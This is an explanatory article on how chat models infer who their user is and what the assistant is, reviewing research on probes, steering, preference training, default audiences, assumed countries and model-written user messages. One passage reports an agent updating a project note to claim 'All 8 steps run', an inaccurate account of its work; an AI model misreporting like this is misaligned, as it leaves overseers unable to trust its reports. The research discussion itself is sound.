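# What Language Models Assume About Their Users and About Themselves

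## How a chat model fills in both sides of a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the document and runs the network again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, usually with little information about the user. Someone who types "What causes a fever?" rarely adds an age, an occupation or a reason for asking, and the developer may have specified little about the assistant beyond its name. Any answer therefore involves assumptions about both the user and the assistant, because a good explanation for a worried parent is a poor one for a nurse, and an assistant with medical knowledge should give a definite answer where a general helper might only suggest seeing a doctor.

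A model's *user profile* is what it has inferred about the person it is answering; many papers call this the "user model". Its *self-profile* is what it assumes the assistant is, knows and can do. Both can shape an answer without appearing in it.

### Why predicting text means guessing at authors

Before a chat reaches the model, software joins the messages into one document, with a marker before each to show whose turn it is. The document often begins with a *system prompt* from the developer or operator, which the user usually cannot see. The user's message comes next, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model processes the whole document as one sequence of tokens, and it can predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's.

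The tendency to infer who is speaking comes from *pre-training*, the stage in which developers train the network to predict books, web pages, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a forum discussion will continue requires some model of the participants, including their goals and writing styles. Modelling the intended reader also helps, because writers adjust to their audience. A paediatrician writes about fever differently for a waiting-room leaflet than for a journal, so a network that can tell which it is after a few lines will predict the rest more accurately.

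*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy experiment with an encyclopedia written by three equally common kinds of author. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions which that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, with no information about authorship, and trained a small network to predict them. The encyclopedia as a whole is inconsistent, but to predict it well, a network has to infer the kind of author from the first few propositions of each article.

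Finding out whether a network has done this requires looking inside it. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Steering* tests whether the network does use it. Researchers change the activations h, for instance by replacing them with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with the property and α sets the strength, and check whether the output changes to match.

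Andreas's network passed both tests. A probe on its activations at the fifth token of an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a similar result with real text, from an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Both networks are far simpler than a chat model, and a reviewer's attitude is a much cruder trait than a reader's medical knowledge, but the results show that a network trained only to predict text, with no labels for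 authors, can learn to infer traits of the author.

### What post-training adds

A pre-trained network will continue a dialogue, but it has not been trained to favour helpful replies. Further training, called *post-training*, turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the network on example conversations to make the assistant's replies more probable. They then reinforce replies that people or automatic judges rate highly.

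In the first of these steps, most developers set the training error on the prompt to zero, so that only errors in the assistant's response change the network. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this as the most common practice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for one version of its model, with error computed on every assistant turn and nothing else. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the model likewise learns to predict the assistant's reasoning and final answer, but not the system prompt or the user's message. Some researchers instead give errors on the prompt a small weight.

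Masking excludes the user's words from the training loss, but the network still reads them and can learn to use whatever in them helps it predict a good reply. It gets no direct practice at writing those words. Post-training therefore probably sharpens the parts of the user profile that affect the answer and leaves the rest unchanged or lets it weaken.

The evidence on decay is mixed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well various models predict what real people typed to ChatGPT, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The pre-trained version of Llama 3 8B scored 98.3 and its assistant version 26.2, so assistant training had not made users' messages harder to predict. Familiarity with the chat format may account for much of that gain. A model that the researchers trained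 specifically on the user's side scored 5.6, and such models did better when they started from the pre-trained network rather than the assistant. The paper concludes that a pre-trained model is neutral between the two roles.

Assistants also imitate users poorly. When GPT-4o played the user, its opening messages were less varied than those of real people (74% against 94% on a measure of distinct words). GPT-4o's success as the assistant on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the purpose-built simulated user replaced GPT-4o in the user's role. These results bear only indirectly on user profiles, because writing a user's messages is a different skill from drawing conclusions from them. But they suggest that an assistant that handles clear, cooperative requests may misread the partial and oddly phrased ones that people send.

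### The claim in two parts

The central claim about chat models is that, when a prompt doesn't specify an audience, the model's answer depends partly on what it infers the user knows and wants, and on what it infers the assistant should know.

Andreas gave an early version of the general idea, arguing that language models sometimes form "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text and of other people mentioned in it, and that these representations influence what the model writes next. Andreas was writing about documents in general, and focused more on authors than readers. In a chat, though, the user writes the question and reads the reply, so an inference about the author is also an inference about the audience.

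*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, draws out the consequences for the assistant's side by distinguishing the network from the characters whose lines it writes. The network is like a law of physics, and the characters are like objects that move according to it, so the same network can write a professor's lines and then a crank's. Pre-training also rewards realism over truth, since an accurate prediction of what a mistaken person would write includes the mistake. The assistant character may therefore be ignorant of something even though the network contains the right answer. Marks and colleagues, who credit both Andreas and janus, call their own version the persona selection model, where a *persona* is a bundle of traits, knowledge and manner that a model gives to a speaker.

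An answer supports the claim about the user if it changes to suit them when only a fact about them changes. The evidence is stronger if a probe can find that fact in the model's activations and steering can reproduce the change. Answers that stay the same for users with plainly different needs would count against the claim. So would signs that the model is only copying the prompt's length and vocabulary, because a long technical question can produce a long technical answer without any inference about the user.

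The claim about the assistant can be tested by keeping the question the same and changing who is supposed to be answering. Andreas discusses an early example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, the figure rose to 58%, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, it fell below 20%. None of these prompts supplied facts needed to answer the questions, so the model could have avoided at least some of its errors under the ordinary prompt.

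Even the best prompt left 42% of the questions wrong, and these remaining errors make the claim about the assistant hard to test. Marks and colleagues compare the problem to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, they suspect a limit of the network. If a new description of the assistant removes an error, the error came at least partly from the self-profile. It probably came from elsewhere if it remains under every description tried, although an untried description might still remove it.

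### How people do it

People face the same problem whenever they speak, and philosophers and psychologists studied it long before chatbots existed. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the term *common ground* for the information that people in a conversation presume they share. *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) illustrates the idea with two people planning a day out. They agree that it will be sunny, so that is common ground, but they have not settled whether it will be warm enough for the beach. If one of them asserts that it will be, they are proposing to add this to the common ground, and it is added if the other accepts. Both then interpret later remarks in light of it.

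The common ground can also be wrong, and people have ways to correct it. In another of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's examples, Alice mentions seeing John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam. The reply shows that Bob wrongly assumed John was studying, and Alice corrects him in one sentence by explaining that John was reading a novel. A chat model can also correct a false assumption if the user notices it and objects, but a user who receives an answer at the wrong level may think it is the only answer.

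Psychologists use the term *audience design* for fitting what one says to the listener. In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied it by having people describe pictures of a city. Speakers gave longer descriptions to listeners who did not know the city, used more proper names with listeners who did, and needed fewer words as the conversation went on. *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* reports that language models behave similarly on tasks modelled on this study, though the shortening over time seemed to depend on whether the user's prompts were also getting shorter.

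Audience design is harder for people when the audience is mixed. Sterken and Kirkpatrick use the term *context collapse* for the merging of distinct audiences into one, a problem familiar from communication technology. A model answering a question without context has much the same problem, because the user could be a parent, a student or a doctor, and the model has no sign of which.

### Weighing the likely readers

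Probability theory gives a compact way to describe that position. Let x be everything in the prompt, y a possible answer, u a kind of user and a an assistant persona. Then

p(y | x) = Σ over u, a of p(u, a | x) · p(y | x, u, a)

The first factor on the right is the probability of each pairing of user and persona, given the prompt. The second is the probability of the answer if that pairing were the true one. Summing their product over all pairings gives the probability of the answer. The formula is an identity that holds for any system once someone has defined u and a, so it is not evidence that a network contains anything like the two factors. Testing for that requires probes and steering. The formula is useful because it separates two ways an answer can go wrong. The model may be wrong about who is asking, or it may be right and still write badly for that person.

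The probabilities a model assigns to different kinds of exchange also change as it writes the answer. Andreas notes that a model starts with no commitment to a particular speaker, and that each sampled token adds information about one. An answer that happens to open with "pyrogenic cytokines" makes a specialist exchange more probable, so the next sentence will tend to be technical too.

An invented example shows how the weights determine the default. Suppose 70% of the people who ask "What causes a fever?" are lay readers, 25% are students and 5% are clinicians. The model can give a plain answer or a technical one, and each group would rate the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column shows the weights after the user adds "I'm a nurse".

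| Reader | Share, bare question | Share after "I'm a nurse" | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 70% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Student | 25% | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Clinician | 5% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the bare question, the plain answer averages 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.79, and the technical one averages 0.43. After "I'm a nurse", the technical answer averages 0.84 and the plain one about 0.30. Only the weights have changed, not the ratings. By Bayes' rule, for the weights to shift this much, a clinician would have to be 224 times as likely as a lay reader to include those words.

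If the training text always gave each group of readers the answer it rates higher, a pure predictor would respond to the bare question with the plain answer 70% of the time and the technical one 30% of the time, matching the readership. A system trained to maximise the average rating would give the plain answer every time, so students and clinicians, who make up 30% of readers, would always get the answer they like less.

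Developers seldom have ratings like these. They mostly have comparisons, in which a person picks one of two answers, and these may not favour the answer with the best average rating. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed what happens when the choices depend on something missing from the training data, such as the kind of person choosing. They proved that standard preference training then ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative. This ranking matches the ranking by average rating when differences between people act like random noise that affects every answer alike. The two can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off customers. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid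 programme for low-income students, so training suppresses information that the poorer students badly need.

In the fever example, both methods choose the plain answer because the 70% who prefer it prefer it strongly. The methods would disagree if lay readers rated the technical answer 0.85 instead of 0.3. Its average would rise to 0.815, above the plain answer's 0.79, but lay readers would still slightly prefer the plain answer, so it would still win 70% of the comparisons.

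Real choices are noisier than that, which helps because people who barely prefer one answer will often pick the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by making the chance that a person chooses an answer depend on how much better they find it. A parameter, β, sets how sharply choices follow preferences. In the altered fever example, the technical answer gets 51% of choices when β = 5, but the plain answer gets 54% when β = 20. So the default can depend on how decisively people choose as well as on what they want.

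Gölz and colleagues describe the standard method as fitting a single "mythical user" to everyone's choices. They divide the best possible average benefit to users by the average a method delivers, and call the worst-case ratio the method's *distortion*. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or roughly 2.5 when β is 5. The standard method's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially when training must also keep the model close to its pre-trained version. A given product may do much better than these worst cases, but they show that a default learned from approval isn't necessarily the one that serves readers best on average.

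All of this assumes that every reader gets the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that services with user accounts can use custom instructions, settings and stored memories to answer different people differently. A fresh chat has none of these, so the question's wording is the only clue to who is asking.

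## Finding which reader the model writes for when none is named

When a prompt doesn't specify a reader, a model still has to pitch its answer to someone. The reader its answer fits is the *assumed audience*. Researchers can identify this audience from the model's writing in two main ways. They can compare the default answer with the model's answers to the same question for named readers, or they can have the model write the user's side of the conversation and see what kind of user it writes.

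### Comparing the default answer with answers for named readers

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose questions that people with very different knowledge might ask.
2. Collect answers to each question with no reader described.
3. Collect answers to the same questions for several named readers, changing only the description of the reader.
4. Measure all the answers in the same ways, and find which reader's answers the default ones most resemble.

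Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, did this on a large scale. They had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 "why" questions from 50 examples such as "Why is the sky blue?", then removed duplicates and questions too specialised for lay people. That left 13,392 questions, a little under half of them about science and technology. Four models answered the questions for three readers: someone with a basic elementary-school education, a curious layperson who had finished high school, and someone with a PhD in the question's field who might use the answer in teaching. A fourth prompt, the default, named no reader.

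Like the other prompts, the default prompt told the model that it was an expert in the field, asked for a concise explanation and ruled out greetings and ornamental words. Using the same instructions throughout made the four conditions comparable but also fixed part of the assistant's self-profile. The results therefore show whom the model writes for when it is told to be a concise expert, and they might differ in an ordinary chat.

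The table gives GPT-4's averages. "Uncommon words" is the share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English. Flesch reading ease is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), so a lower score means harder text. The Dale–Chall and Linsear Write scales also combine sentence length with word difficulty, but on these a higher score means harder text. The last column is (d − e) / (g − e), where d, e and g are the averages for the default, elementary and graduate answers. A value of 0 means the default average matches the elementary one, and 1 means it matches the graduate one.

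| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.63 | 7.08 | 8.46 | 5.07 | 0.11 |
| Reading time (seconds) | 6.36 | 10.57 | 13.93 | 7.81 | 0.19 |
| Uncommon words | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Flesch reading ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 0.67 |
| Dale–Chall | 9.31 | 9.84 | 10.55 | 10.35 | 0.84 |
| Linsear Write | 11.67 | 12.15 | 13.21 | 13.16 | 0.97 |

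Joshi and colleagues conclude that the default answers resemble the high-school ones on every measure, but their figures are more mixed. GPT-4's default answers are nearly as short as its elementary ones, their vocabulary is close to high-school level, and on two of the readability formulas they score close to the PhD ones. They combine brevity with fairly difficult language, which GPT-4's answers for the named readers do not. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, shows this combination even more clearly. Its default answers averaged 4.24 sentences, closest to the 3.29 it wrote for the elementary reader, yet they were slightly harder to read than the ones it wrote for the PhD.

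The request for concision may explain this. A description of the reader gives the model a reason to explain terms or add detail, and without one it may just shorten its answer. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used only one measure could have reported an elementary, high-school or graduate audience, depending on the measure.

The comparison also works only as an average over many questions, because single answers vary too much to classify. Within each condition, GPT-4's reading-ease scores had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points, while the default and high-school averages were less than 5 points apart.

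The reference answers may also not suit their intended readers. GPT-4's answers for the elementary reader had an average reading ease of 53.8, which the usual conversion puts at tenth to twelfth grade. The averages for the other two readers fall in the college range. An answer can therefore resemble the "elementary" answers and still be too hard for someone with an elementary education.

Joshi and colleagues checked the fit with two human studies. In one, raters acting as educators read GPT-4's tailored answers to 400 questions, without knowing the intended reader, and chose the level each answer suited. The majority choice of three raters matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Raters placed most answers at high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers, who were not experts in the subjects, had also chosen texts from the web, taking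 the elementary ones from the forum Explain Like I'm Five and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. Raters matched 79% of these to the right level. The sample is small, but the result suggests people can tell the levels apart when the writing differs enough.

In the other study, participants judged answers as learners. Each first saw an answer at a random level and reported whether it introduced a new idea. Those who learned nothing new got a harder answer, and those who could not connect the new idea to anything they knew got an easier one. The web texts were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's answers in relative terms, even though the researchers used only GPT-4 answers that raters had placed at the intended level. People with graduate degrees in physics fared worst, getting an informative answer at their own level for 19% of questions. Some of that reflects the questions,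 since one participant with a high-school education found nothing new even in the graduate-level account of day and night.

The topic of a question also seems to affect which reader a model writes for. When raters found an answer simpler than intended, the question tended to resemble those on Explain Like I'm Five. If a familiar kind of question can override an explicit description of the reader, it probably has at least as much influence when there is no description. If so, a model is unlikely to assume the same reader for every topic, and a result from "why" questions may not hold for questions about tax or programming.

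### Newer models and other judges

ELI-WHY tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and three small models, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Panigrahi and August (2026) came closest to repeating the study in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a smaller GPT-5 model to answer each of 98 scientific questions in five versions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

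Length followed the reader closely, and GPT-5.1's answers grew at every step for 98% of the questions. Vocabulary followed the reader less closely, with the share of unfamiliar words rising at every step for only 5% of questions with GPT-5.1 and 46% with the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode. The steps between experts were the least reliable, which may be reasonable, since a senior researcher doesn't obviously need more jargon than a postdoc. When the readers ranged from a child to an expert, the figure rose to 80% for Claude but only 18% for GPT-5.1. A few widely spaced readers therefore make a better scale for finding an assumed audience than many similar ones.

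Panigrahi and August had no default condition in this test, so it doesn't show whom these models write for when no reader is named. Their user study comes closer. Sixteen people, mostly with scientific backgrounds, used an ordinary chat with GPT-5 mini to explore unfamiliar topics. Thirteen found the level inconsistent, with too much jargon or detail in some answers and too little in others, and seven eventually described the level they wanted. The model may have assumed different audiences from question to question, but uneven writing for a single audience could produce the same complaint.

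The result also depends on who judges the explanations. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), three language models matched every tailored explanation to its intended audience, and they ranked generic explanations near the middle for every audience. Human raters in ELI-WHY scored only 50%. The two studies used explanations from different systems, so the gap may reflect better tailoring, but models may also detect signs of tailoring that make no difference to a human reader. Anyone using a model as the judge should check a sample of its verdicts against the judgments of people from the intended audience.

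### Which country the answer assumes

Reading level is a matter of degree, so estimating it takes many answers. Questions about law or public services allow a clearer test, because the right answer depends on where the user lives. If a model answers a question about unemployment insurance with US rules, its assumption that the user lives in the US is a *revealed belief*, meaning an assumption about the user that a researcher can infer from the answer.

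For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 prompts on such subjects without naming a country, each in English and Chinese. Four American and three Chinese models answered them under three system-prompt conditions, and a bilingual annotator labeled which country, if any, each of the 2,520 answers assumed. With no added system prompt, about 24% of the answers to English prompts assumed the United States, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. About 51% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China.

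Another condition instructed the models to give only their single best answer. The US share for English prompts rose to 74.5%, while the China share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, at 53.3%. It makes sense for a model to hedge in English, because English speakers live under many legal systems, but the instruction removed most of the hedging without adding any information about the user. A short-answer instruction in a product's system prompt could do the same without the developer noticing, although a plain instruction to be helpful, direct and concise did not.

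All seven models leaned towards the country associated with the prompt's language. Language is a poor guide for a Chinese speaker in Germany who needs German rules. Wang and Suresh could not tell whether the lean came from the training text, human feedback, the translations or the providers' hidden instructions. Their prompts were bare phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get answers for the wrong country.

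*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used English questions that people had typed to chatbots. When the question gave no sign of a country, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell back on US laws, institutions or norms in about 9% of answers. Many everyday questions have the same answer everywhere, so the rate among those that depend on location is probably higher. Web search did not lower the overall rate, which was 13% with search. The scoring rule can change such figures. In *Location Not Found* (2026), the judge counts only the answers that a model presents as correct, so a passing comparison with the United States doesn't count as an assumption.

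Ceron and colleagues also checked whether answers were safe for children, elderly people, people with mental illness and people in financial difficulty when the model knew nothing about the user beyond the question. About 10% of the answers produced without search failed this check. In those cases the models apparently wrote for a healthy and financially secure adult, or at least did not allow for anyone else.

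### Culture, education and gender

Evidence on other defaults is harder to interpret, because much of it is about the assistant rather than the reader it assumes. To find a model's "default culture", *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) asked each model questions from the World Values Survey 20 times, with no information about the user, and took the most common answer to each. Repeating the questions is good practice for any of these tests, since a single answer may be a fluke. But the result describes the values the model expresses when it speaks for itself, which may differ from those it assumes its readers hold.

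*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' ratings of texts with those of human annotators. With no persona in the prompt, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated annotators, and there was no default gender. Models without assistant training were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most models with assistant training were closest to the youngest. These ratings don't establish which reader a model writes for, since a model that rates texts like a college-educated person could still explain things to users as if they had left school at sixteen.

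Gender defaults also appear when models invent people. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had older models create characters from personality test results. GPT-3.5 and a Claude 3.5 model tended to create women, two Llama models tended to create men, and about 29% of GPT-4o's characters were non-binary. Because the models were asked to invent these characters, the results are weak evidence about the gender a model assumes in someone asking for help, but they suggest that any such default would vary between models. A direct test would need questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, much as the answers to Wang and Suresh's questions depend on the country.

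### Letting the model write the user's message

A chat model can also predict the user's messages, so a researcher can add the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write the message. This requires control over the chat format, which open-weight models allow.

A model that writes the user's message after only a system prompt has to invent the user. In one sample, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct wrote a request for a Python program to generate random passwords, with a list of requirements. One sample is too few to generalize from, but several hundred would show how often the invented users are programmers, students or parents. A researcher can also start the user's message and let the model finish it, or have the model write the user's reply to an answer, which shows whether the invented user finds the answer too simple, too difficult or about right.

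In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whether models can write a sensible reply as the user. Eleven open-weight models answered questions from five benchmarks and then wrote the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it responded to something specific in the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict as human annotators in about 90% of a sample.

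The results depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token. With this setting, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced no genuine follow-ups on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and none of the eleven models tested exceeded 2%. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 0% to 22%. Ability on the task made little difference. The largest Qwen model solved 96.8% of the problems but wrote genuine follow-ups in only 0.8% of cases at temperature 0. The benchmark also mattered. On hard science questions, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models reached 17% to 21% even at temperature 0.

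When the models failed, Qwen models usually repeated the original question, gpt-oss models mostly copied or continued the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote out a plan as if it were still the assistant. These messages contain almost no information about an assumed reader, so a researcher has to discard them and sample again.

Informal samples from August 2026 show how much two other models differ. Given the start of a user's message in broken English about installing a programming tool, Qwen 3 32B continued in much the same style, with slightly more polish. When a message opened with a plan to hurt people, its continuation made the writer merely curious. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, could barely write as the user. It either repeated one word over and over or switched to the assistant's voice and offered help.

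### Why a poor user's message proves little

The test cannot show that a model like Gemma has no picture of its user, because post-training gives a model practice at using clues about people but usually none at writing what they would say. A doctor who can tell at once that a patient is frightened might likewise write poor dialogue for that patient.

Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model writes from what it represents internally. They also consider two explanations from training. A model trained mostly on single exchanges will predict a new question after every answer, and the marker that ends the assistant's turn may have come to signal the end of the conversation. The marker can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3.5 models share a chat format and their rates at temperature 0 still ranged from 0% to 13% on the hardest science questions.

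Two experiments suggest that the ability to write the user's part is often present but hidden. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer raised GLM-4.7's rate on GSM8K from 1% to 55%, because the simulated user now had something obvious to ask for. The same cut had no effect on Qwen3.5-27B. In the other experiment, training Qwen3.5-2B on longer conversations raised its rate on a test of instruction-following from 1% to 48%, even though the training counted errors only on the assistant's turns and so never directly taught the model to write the user's. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to 40%.

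A user message written by the model can mislead even when it is fluent. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's task, with heads for a probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A real user's coin has no such bias, so the assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote for the user.

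The users a model invents are best treated as a source of guesses about which reader it writes for. If they are mostly programmers, researchers can then check whether the model's ordinary answers also suit programmers better than other people. Linear probes can detect a user profile directly in the model's activations, without having the model write as the user.

### When the model assumes the reader has seen everything

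A model can also assume that the reader knows more than they do. This is most visible when it works as an *agent*, carrying out a long task by running programs, reading files and acting on the results. By the end, it has processed hundreds of pages that the user may never have opened, and its report may use labels it made up along the way. One coding agent wrote of a "3-submission backtest budget", and its user had to ask what that meant.

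Corrections can cause a subtler mismatch between the reader a model writes for and the people who later read the text. If a user spots a mistake in a draft and asks for a fix, the model may write that the result is 10, not 5, because the earlier calculation counted something twice. The user will understand this, but later readers never saw the 5. In one software project, a note said that only the first step worked, and an agent updated it to say "All 8 steps run". New readers would have had no reason to suspect that any steps didn't run.

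In Stalnaker's terms, the model treats its whole context as common ground, when the reader shares only part of it. A model can make this error even in a short task. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares policy briefs by experts with briefs that models wrote from the same scientific papers. In one example, the expert describes the study's three scenarios in plain words, while DeepSeek-V3 uses unexplained jargon and acronyms. The model had been told that its readers were policymakers, but it still wrote as if they had the paper in front of them.

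Several explanations are plausible, though none has strong experimental support. During training, the judge that scores an agent's report often sees the full record of its work, so it doesn't penalize a report that depends on that record. Agents also write many of their messages to other agents or as notes to themselves, and those readers may be able to follow shorthand that confuses people. Finally, a model often can't tell whether the user has been watching every step or has just returned after being away.

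A simple test is to give the model's report to someone who has not seen the work and ask what was done, what the result was and what remains uncertain. The researcher then has the model rewrite the report for someone who has not seen the work, and asks a new person the same questions. If the second reader does much better, the original report probably relied on too much shared knowledge. If both readers struggle, the model may be bad at explaining. A small language model is a doubtful substitute for the human readers, since a weak model may be confused by different things than a capable person who lacks the background.

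## Telling the model how much the reader knows

Users can describe the reader in the prompt instead of leaving the model to guess. An explicit description, such as "I am a nurse", is a *stated cue*. It can affect an answer's style (length, vocabulary and reading difficulty), its content (what it includes or leaves out) and its correctness. These effects need to be measured separately because one can change without the others. A model might explain the same facts to a nurse in longer words, or keep its usual vocabulary and drop a warning that a nurse would probably know. People who mention their job or education usually want an explanation better suited to what they know, and few would expect less accurate information.

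### Measuring reading difficulty

Studies of style often report the *Flesch–Kincaid grade*, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs in order to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula uses the same two ratios as the Flesch reading ease score, but here a higher number means harder text. "A fever helps your body fight germs" has seven words and nine syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 9/7 − 15.59 = 2.3, or about second grade. "Pyrogenic cytokines elevate the hypothalamic set point" also has seven words, but its 18 syllables give it a grade of 17.5, beyond a four-year university degree. Sentence length adds 2.73 to both results, so the difference comes from the syllables.

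The formula doesn't account for meaning. "Sepsis can cause shock" gets a grade of 0.7, although many adults could not define sepsis, and doctors use "shock" for a dangerous failure of the circulation. Panigrahi and August considered Flesch scores an unreliable measure of complexity and relied instead on unfamiliar words, length and the number of separate facts. The grade is still a reasonable way to compare a model's answers to the same question for different readers, but it doesn't measure whether readers understood them.

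### Changes in style

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 play a physician and write a short speech telling a patient about a diagnosis. The 156 prompts followed one template and varied the patient's age, sex, region of origin, illness and education. The average grade level of Claude's speeches rose from about 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree. GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Region and sex made little difference.

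Age explains a little of this. The models wrote more simply for children, and the patients aged 8 and 12 are all in the lowest education group, where they make up 12 of the 60 prompts. But even if Claude's speeches for children averaged a fourth-grade level, its speeches for adults with a high-school education would average grade 7.5, still far below 12.1.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 both adjusted their writing to the reader's education, but not enough. US health organisations recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level, and GPT-4o wrote more than two grades above that even for the least educated patients. Joshi and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers for readers with an elementary education were also too difficult.

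The models can't simply have copied the difficulty of the prompt, because only a few words about education changed. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, provide more direct evidence that models use a profile of the user. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences from beginners, and took the difference as a direction for user expertise. Steering Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B towards expertise made their answers harder to read, and steering them the other way made the answers easier. A user's stated profession also moved the activations further towards expertise when it was relevant to the question. These are small models, but they apparently distinguish expertise in the subject from having a skilled job.

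The audience-design experiments modelled on Isaacs and Clark test an even narrower kind of knowledge. In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, three models described 80 photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. Some prompts came from a user who lived and worked in the city, and others from a user who lived in an isolated region outside the US and had never been abroad. The table gives the averages when the user simply asked for a description.

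| Model | Words, local | Words, stranger | Proper nouns, local | Proper nouns, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 87.9 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 125.9 | 164.8 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 4% | 1% |

All three models wrote more for the stranger and used fewer names, as Isaacs and Clark's speakers did. The description of the stranger may also suggest limited schooling or English, so unfamiliarity with the city may not be the only reason for the extra words. The change in names is more clearly tied to unfamiliarity, because "Rockefeller Plaza" helps only a reader who has heard of it. When the user wanted enough visual detail to draw the scene, GPT-4o wrote 159 words for the local and 161 for the stranger, which makes sense because a name doesn't help anyone draw a building.

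In other experiments in the series, the models described the same pictures three times in one conversation. GPT-4o's second description of five pictures was about 40 words shorter than its first when the user's messages were also getting shorter. When the messages stayed the same length, the second description was no shorter, and with sixteen pictures it was about 34 words longer. Shorter descriptions later in a conversation are therefore weak evidence that a model is tracking what the user already knows. The gap between the local and the stranger is better evidence, because it appeared whether or not the messages got shorter.

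Length alone is an unreliable sign that a model has adjusted to its reader. The stranger to the city got longer descriptions, while the less educated readers in Joshi and colleagues' study got shorter answers. Both can be reasonable, because describing a building without its name takes more words, while an explanation for a beginner can skip details. A longer answer also doesn't necessarily contain more facts. In Panigrahi and August's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote more for a more expert reader, but the number of separate facts rose with every step up in expertise for only 43% of questions. Some of the added text explained a technical term in simple words.

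### What the answer leaves out

Readers can easily notice a change in vocabulary, but an omission is harder to spot because they would need to know what a fuller answer contains.

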